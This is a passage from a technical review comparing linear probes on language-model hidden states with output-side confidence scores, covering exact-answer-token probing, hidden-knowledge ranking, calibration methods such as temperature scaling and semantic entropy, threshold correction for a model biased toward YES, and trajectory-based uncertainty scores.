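Early probes usually took the hidden state at a fixed position, such as the last token of the prompt or answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued that this misses much of the evidence. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only the tokens for "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. They called such tokens the exact answer tokens and used a second language model to find them.

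The experiments used free-form answers from two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on ten datasets. At each token position, a linear probe predicted whether the answer was correct. The probe performed well immediately after the prompt, got worse as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens and improved again, less strongly, near the end. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

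The output-side baselines were the mean and minimum of the token logits or probabilities, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table compares AUROC on trivia (TriviaQA), maths, and Winobias, a test of whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Model and dataset | Best output-side score | Best probe at another position | Probe at the exact answer |
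|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer tokens improved on earlier probes in every row, but its advantage over output-based scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to 0.33 for Mistral on Winobias. Using only these tokens also helped the output-based scores. On trivia, taking the minimum logit over them raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. Comparing a probe at these tokens with a logit score over the whole answer would therefore overstate the benefit of hidden states, because part of the gain comes from finding the answer in the text.

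Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. This improved accuracy on trivia, Winobias and maths. The gain was small when the model was mostly right, but in some groups of questions it reached 30 to 40 points over the usual ways of choosing an answer. On these questions, the model mostly gave one wrong answer, split its samples between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers. Here majority voting often picks a wrong answer even when the right one is among the samples. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text. They present the selection method as a diagnostic tool, not a way to reduce errors in practice.

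Another set of probes used the hidden states of a model's single greedy answer to predict how its 30 sampled answers would be distributed. Across the four models, these probes detected questions to which the model gave many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at detecting questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. A service most needs another signal for these errors, because agreement between samples makes them look reliable.

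The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. The probes had little advantage over the best logit score on the same test set, so the AUROC values above 0.5 in most tests may not reflect a general representation of truth. The scoring also favoured the probes, since it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the direction had reversed. A live service could not correct such a reversal without labelled examples from the new task.

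Probes did transfer between tasks that needed similar skills, both among datasets that required recalling facts and among those that required common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models encode several skill-specific notions of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports a similar result for 16 open models. Commonly used probes did not find a reliable direction for truth that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. A service that relied on one of these probes would therefore need to identify the kind of task in each request.

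### Ranking answers that the model never writes

A probe that detects errors may only be measuring uncertainty. Evidence that an answer is wrong does not show that the model has stored the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank every correct answer to a question above every plausible wrong one. For a question $q$ and a scoring function $S$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$. The knowledge score is the share of pairs in the right order:

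$$K_q(S) = \frac{\left|\{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega : S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\}\right|}{|\Omega|}.$$

An external scoring function can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a higher average score than every external function by a statistically significant margin.

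One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores for six candidate answers, the first two of which are correct.

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
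| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" comes above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so the score is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count as a correct pair, so the score is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones and scores 1. Its relative advantage over P(True), the best external scoring method here, is (1 − 0.625)/0.625, or 60%.

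The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the tested model and used a language model to grade them. They added the correct answer from the dataset if the tested model had not produced it. The internal function was a linear probe on the tested model's hidden state after it had read the question and a candidate answer. The probe's training questions shared no people, companies or other entities with the test questions, so the probe could not learn the test facts during training.

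The external functions were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe beat all of them for each of three models on all four types of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external function was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the advantage was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B. P(True) was always the best external function and accounted for Llama's small gap. The size of the hidden knowledge therefore depends heavily on which questions researchers ask the model about its own answers.

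In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the answer never appeared in 1,000 samples from the model. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. Repeated sampling is therefore unlikely to recover these facts, however well a service chooses among the samples.

The practical gain is limited. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a real service would not have that answer to add. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so it does not show how much the probe would improve on it.

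The knowledge score also poses a difficulty for control because it compares answers to the same question, while a service deciding when to abstain must compare answers to different questions. Gekhman and colleagues note that a score can do well at one task and badly at the other. In the Volvo example, the probe ranks all the answers correctly but gives even the best one a probability below 0.5, so a rule that accepted only answers above 0.5 would reject them all, including both correct ones.

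### Economic statistics, causal questions and clinical evidence

Researchers have since reported similar gaps outside trivia, including in forecasting. Three of these studies compare hidden states with the model's written answer or its Yes/No probabilities. Critics often reply that these baselines are weak and therefore inflate the gap.

Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England tested whether language models store economic statistics that they do not output accurately. They gave a language model prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear model to predict the true figure from the hidden state at the last token. The data covered 3,142 US counties, regions in Europe, and 1,986 listed US companies. For US counties, no state appeared in both the training and test sets. They compared the linear model's predictions with the numbers the language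 model wrote, scoring both by rank correlation with the true figures.

For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written numbers were at least as good as the linear model's estimates. Llama 3 8B wrote the exact population of many counties. The linear model did much better on less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, for which the written answers clustered on a few values. On the county and company data, the linear model's average advantage was 16 percentage points for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

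Letting a model reason before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote better estimates than Qwen 2.5 32B, the general model it was built from, but a linear model on the general model's hidden states was still more accurate and needed far less computation. However, the linear model had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of each statistic, usually at least a few dozen. Buckmann and colleagues also tried putting examples in the prompt, but the simple unfinished sentence gave more accurate answers on average. They did not compare the linear model with the full distribution of numbers that the language model might have written.

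Ding and Zhang's study of fictional worlds used the next-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its output-side baseline. The gap appeared in all eight models and did not shrink with size, up to 72 billion parameters. An offset in the logits is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the gap remained after Platt scaling, which refits the slope and offset of the Yes/No scores.

Changing the question worked much better. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when it had to say whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when it had to choose between two options that stated the two causal directions. Step-by-step reasoning also recovered much of the loss. The right answer was therefore available from the output when the question was asked in a better format, and a service that knew which format to use would not need a probe.

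The probe has weaknesses too. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly overlapped with the format of the questions. In a set of tests with stricter controls, the probe and the model's answers were both right, so the gap between them disappeared. When the researchers held out two related types of question from the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model answered every question correctly. A controller that relied on this probe instead of the model's answers would have made the system much less accurate on those questions.

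The largest comparison, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), tested whether models represent how well a clinical claim is supported, which is different from whether it is true. The study took 20,611 claims from recommendations, trial reports and lists of abandoned medical practices, and graded their support as high, moderate, low or very low. For each of 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a linear probe predicted the grade from the hidden state at the end of the claim. The study compared the probe's predictions with the grades the model stated when asked.

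The models' stated grades were usually wrong. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, or 21.8% when the prompt included examples, compared with about 47% for the probes. Six models gave no usable grades without examples. Always answering "low" would have been slightly more accurate than the probes, at 48.5%, because "low" was the right grade for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. But the probes separated the grades better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.718.

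A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims did better still, with an AUROC of 0.789. Adding hidden states to it helped none of the 22 models and lowered AUROC by an average of 5.6 points. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two grading systems and tested them on a third, their AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. The probes had mostly learned the vocabulary of particular sources. They can still flag weakly supported claims from familiar sources, with a median AUROC of 0.692, but a plain text classifier does this about as well without access to the model.

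## The view that output probabilities are nearly enough

On clinical claims, Tayebi Arasteh's probes added nothing to a classifier that used only the text. Some researchers similarly doubt that probes add much to a model's own probabilities. They accept that probes can recover answers that models do not give, but think most of this information is already in the next-token distribution. They argue that systems lose it by using a bad threshold or summarizing the distribution poorly. Engineers can fix both problems without access to hidden states.

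A bad threshold can explain a gap in accuracy, such as the one Burns and colleagues partly closed by shifting the threshold. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the 0.33 AUROC advantage that Orgad and colleagues found on Winobias must have another cause, such as a poor choice of output score.

### Temperature and label bias

The idea that a classifier's scores can be informative but badly scaled is older than chatbots. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that image and document classifiers typically had calibration errors of 4% to 10%, mostly from overconfidence. They suggest that the training objective is a cause, because even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the loss by raising its confidence.

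Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting $T = 2$ changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training. For one 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, this cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fitted a matrix of numbers, overfitted and raised the error to 25.5%.

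Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested calibration in base models (language models without post-training) of up to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. An assistant trained from the same models with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

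They also developed P(True), the strongest output-side score in Gekhman and colleagues' later study. It worked better on short answers when the prompt first showed the model five of its own samples. Separately, they fine-tuned a model with an extra output to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a story-completion task. Training on more tasks, including story completion, raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853. Fine-tuned predictors, like small probes, can therefore transfer poorly between tasks.

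Temperature scaling cannot change an answer, because the highest logit stays the highest, so it cannot correct a model that favours one label regardless of the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in GPT-3, an early large language model, by asking it to label film reviews after a few labelled examples. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, near the end of it, or common in ordinary text.

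These biases mostly shifted all the scores in one direction. For one prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%. To estimate the shift without labelled reviews, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which should make both labels equally likely. In one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and chose the label with the largest result:

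$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{p_k}{p_k^{\text{N/A}}}.$$

Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

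Changing the threshold cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing, such as variation in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty about meaning instead. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if a language model judged that each implied the other in the context of the question.

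The probability of a meaning $c$ for a prompt $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Rome" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping the two Paris wordings gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. This version counts samples and ignores token probabilities. It worked about as well as the full version, so a service can use it with a model that returns only text.

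Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe on the final hidden state 0.687. In this comparison, changing how the output was summarized helped more than reading the hidden state. However, the probe was a fairly weak baseline. It was trained on only 400 questions per dataset, and Orgad and colleagues later showed how much probes improve when they read hidden states at the exact answer tokens.

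Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, so it misses errors that a model repeats. It can also raise false alarms when the grouping is too strict. In one example, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

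### Calibration after post-training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Suppose that for each question in a set, a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that share one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the training loss, so training should remove the error. The model can learn this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

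Their experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit this account. When confidence was measured as the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning, base models were reliably calibrated if they answered in a word or a sentence, but not if they reasoned step by step, presumably because they could not predict their final answers in advance. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were not reliably calibrated in any format.

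Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this training from that of the chat format. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models with the same plain prompt and 0.22 for the tuned models in chat format. Accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 73% for the tuned models in chat format. Calibration error in chat format varied widely between models. It was 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

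Part of the overconfidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Presenting it as the user's lowered the calibration error of P(True) by 0.10 on average and requires no labels, retraining or hidden states.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage keeping any probability on alternatives. Ma and colleagues then trained the model to state its confidence after each solution, with separate rewards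 for the solution and the confidence. This reduced the calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Despite these calibration errors, output probabilities can still help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their probabilities separated correct from wrong answers better. The AUROC of the maximum probability ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose an abstention threshold that improved the models' scores when wrong answers lost points. Plaut and colleagues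 conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their prompts asked for a letter with no explanation, so the result may not hold for answers given after long reasoning.

Reasoning can change which confidence score from the output works best. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models that take both images and text with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually made the maximum probability less well calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. Of three scores, the maximum probability was the best calibrated in 13 of the 16 cases without reasoning, and agreement was the best calibrated in 13 of the 16 with reasoning. Using probabilities from a better-calibrated base model is not a reliable substitute for measuring agreement. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning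 LLMs* (2026), agreement between samples beat confidence scores from the base model for all the Qwen3 reasoning models tested. A study that compares a probe only with a reasoning model's maximum probability may therefore overstate the value of hidden states.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much of one gap came from a bad threshold. They used 30 logical argument structures, each written out for 20 topics, giving 600 sets of premises. Given the premises and a candidate conclusion, a model answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Each set appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change, such as a negation or a swapped name. This made 1,200 trials, and the correct answer was YES in half of them and NO in the other half.

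Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options in the question made no difference.

Villuri and colleagues next examined the margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A model restricted to the two answers chooses YES when the margin is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin was above zero in every trial, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But the size of the margin still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, with valid conclusions tending to have larger margins. A linear probe on an earlier hidden state, at layer 18, reached 0.964. The researchers tested each probe on an argument structure that they had not used to train it or to choose the layer.

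The margin alone therefore accounted for 83% of the probe's advantage over chance.

The probe partly detected how plausible the conclusion was, rather than whether it was valid. A probe on states computed without the premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817. But when valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, removing the premises lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model was clearly using the premises on those trials.

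### Moving the threshold

Five invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions fairly well and still give the same answer to all of them.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 3.1 | YES | NO |
| D | Yes | 2.9 | YES | NO |
| E | No | 2.2 | YES | NO |

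With the usual threshold of zero, the model gets three answers right. Even conclusion E has a probability of 0.90 for YES. Raising the threshold to 3.3 corrects C and E but makes D wrong, so four answers are right. Five of the six pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.83. In the sixth pair, D ranks below C, so no threshold can get both right.

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold for Qwen3-0.6B on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each structure in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled trials, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Zhao and colleagues' method, which estimates the bias from an empty input, reached only 55.9%. The model's preference for YES differed when the prompt contained real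 content.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the same trials, so the examples helped mainly by removing the preference for YES. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably added useful computation.

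To test whether thresholds explained failures more widely, the researchers varied the model, question wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was near chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions.

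A threshold fitted for one wording did not always work for another. When the average margins under two wordings differed by two standard deviations, a threshold carried over from one to the other was only 63% to 75% accurate. A service would need to refit the threshold whenever it changed its prompt.

### Three diagnoses

To find out why a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUROC of the margin with that of a probe.

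| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold or add worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Use the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Also low | Neither a new threshold nor a probe will help |

In the third case, a service could still retrieve a document or call a stronger model. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing beyond what the margin did, so a more complex decoder might still succeed. More than one diagnosis can also apply to the same model. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe's extra 0.076 was evidence of some concealment.

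That extra part became much smaller in larger models.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

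The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because in 113 of the 1,200 trials its response contained neither YES nor NO. Using the logits avoided that problem and needed no probe.

The offset did not come from post-training either. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the base 4B model's margins were nearly centred on zero. The offset differs from the overconfidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, which grew with instruction tuning. A model can prefer one answer without being overconfident in whichever answer it chooses, and vice versa.

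Villuri and colleagues built a second task to rule out clues in the wording. An ant follows moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

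On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, close to the "absent" case, so the comparison does not produce a large gap on every task that a model fails. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 was larger than on the logic task, and the margin accounted for only 43% of the probe's advantage over chance. The task with the strictest control therefore gives less support to the claim that output probabilities are nearly enough, at least for a very small model.

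### Visible features of free-text answers

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most earlier studies tested probes. Two other language models judged whether each conclusion was correct. The researchers then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness.

On the 4B model's answers, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a classifier could recognise many errors from the form of the answer. Before the model had written anything, four features of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, also outperformed every probe when tested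 on new structures.

Keyword matching also produced misleading labels, marking 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under strict judging. With keyword labels, probes scored 0.856 and visible features scored 0.870. Because the labels depended partly on wording, a probe could score well by detecting wording instead of correctness, and this advantage carried over to new argument structures.

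These results show that a probe can easily seem to find hidden knowledge when a simple check of the text would be enough, but they do not rule out that hidden states contain useful information about free-text answers. Fragments are easy to spot, but a stronger model's errors may look just like its correct answers, which would make visible features much less useful.

### What a better threshold leaves unexplained

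Researchers who favour hidden states can point to the remaining gap between the probe and the margin. At 8B, the gap's 95% interval runs from just above zero to 0.019. The gap looks tiny partly because both scores are close to 1. The margin puts 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%, so the probe makes little more than half as many ranking errors. Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and both of their tasks were artificial and in English, so their results cannot show whether the gap keeps shrinking in larger models or on ordinary questions.

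Some failures fall outside the three diagnoses. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the model had almost perfectly reversed the labels. No threshold can fix this, and accuracy stayed near 50% after the correction. The information was still in the logits, since reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUROC of 0.97. But a service would need labelled examples to discover that the sign was wrong.

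Other gaps have remained after stronger output-side comparisons. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that probes consistently beat models' own accuracy on several benchmarks. Setting a better threshold for each option might close some of that gap. Thresholds are less likely to explain the gap in Ding and Zhang's fictional worlds, where most of it remained after they refitted the Yes/No scores. They cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between probes and P(True), because that measure depends only on how a score orders the answers to one question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the order unchanged. A better prompt or summary might still close that gap.

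Even in Villuri and colleagues' test, the probe corrected some of the larger model's mistakes. Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong answers in the 1,200 logic trials, and a probe trained on other argument structures got 52 of them right. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model, so it also got about 30 trials wrong that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore have gained about 22 correct answers, or fewer than two per hundred trials.

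## The view that the path of hidden states matters

Most of the probes described so far use one hidden state, at a chosen layer and token. Some researchers think this discards evidence. Two answers can end with similar final states, or with the same probability, after very different computations. For example, one answer may form steadily from layer to layer, while another appears late or reverses an earlier tendency. On this view, the way hidden states change can reveal errors that a probe of a single state misses.

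The final state in principle determines the whole path, so the claim is about what information a simple classifier can use. A few measurements of the path may let such a classifier detect errors that it could not detect from the final state alone.

### Distance and angle across layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs no labelled answers. At each layer, they average the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer. This gives a sequence of vectors $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L$, which they call the Chain-of-Embedding. They then measure the distance $M$ and the angle $A$ between the vectors of neighbouring layers:

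$$M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1}) = \lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert, \qquad A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1}) = \arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}.$$

With Qwen2-7B, correct answers had larger average distances and smaller average angles than wrong ones in all four domains tested. One version of the score, CoE-R, therefore subtracts the angles from the distances:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right).$$

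The denominators correct for differences in how far apart answers start and end. Another version, CoE-C, treats each pair of layers as a complex number with length $M$ and angle $A$, averages these numbers and takes the length of the result. This limits the effect of one extreme value.

On mathematics problems, CoE-R had an average AUROC of 0.694 across seven models, compared with 0.661 for entropy, the best of ten baselines. However, CoE-R failed on Qwen1.5-7B, where it scored 0.384 and CoE-C scored 0.772.

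Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that CoE-R also tended to rank wrong answers above right ones in some newer models that reason at length before answering. On a set of competition maths problems, it scored between 0.29 and 0.42 for three Qwen3 models but 0.72 for SmolLM3-3B, so whether a higher CoE-R value suggests a right or wrong answer depends on the model.

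Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, measure how the state approaches its final value. For each token, they compute the cosine similarity $s^{(\ell)}$ between the state at layer $\ell$ and the state at the last layer, then find the layer $\tau$ where this curve bends most sharply. A stability score is high when the similarity varies little up to the bend. A convergence score is the average slope after it:

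$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\left(s^{(\ell)}-s^{(\ell-1)}\right) = \frac{1-s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the convergence score depends only on where the bend is and how similar the state is at that layer. Two answers that take different routes after the bend can get the same score.

The combined score beat six output-based methods, including semantic entropy, on four question-answering datasets. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.775 for the best alternative. The method also needs only one sampled answer. But its two parts, stability and convergence, were often near chance on their own. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about a conversation, stability scored 0.511 and convergence 0.474, while the combination scored 0.767. Two such weak scores can combine this well only if their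 errors largely offset each other, and Bu and colleagues do call them complementary. They did not compare the method with a probe.

### Features of the feed-forward updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, train a classifier on many measurements of the path to learn which ones indicate errors. They use the feed-forward updates $m_\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, because earlier research linked these updates to factual recall. The path consists of the running sums $s_\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} m_k$, which leave out the attention updates and the initial vector and so trace only one component of the hidden state.

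Eleven features describe the path at each layer, but four of them restate others. One, for example, is 1 minus the cosine between consecutive updates. The remaining seven are:

| Measurement at layer $\ell$ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Size of the update relative to the average, $\mu$ | $\lVert m_\ell\rVert/\mu$ |
| Share of the total path length covered so far | $\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert / \sum_{k}\lVert m_k\rVert$ |
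| Agreement with the previous update | $\cos(m_{\ell-1}, m_\ell)$ |
| Agreement with the sum so far | $\cos(m_\ell, s_{\ell-1})$ |
| Agreement of the sum with its final direction | $\cos(s_\ell, s_L)$ |
| Agreement of the update with the final direction | $\cos(m_\ell, s_L)$ |
| Straightness of the path so far | $\lVert s_\ell\rVert / \sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert$ |

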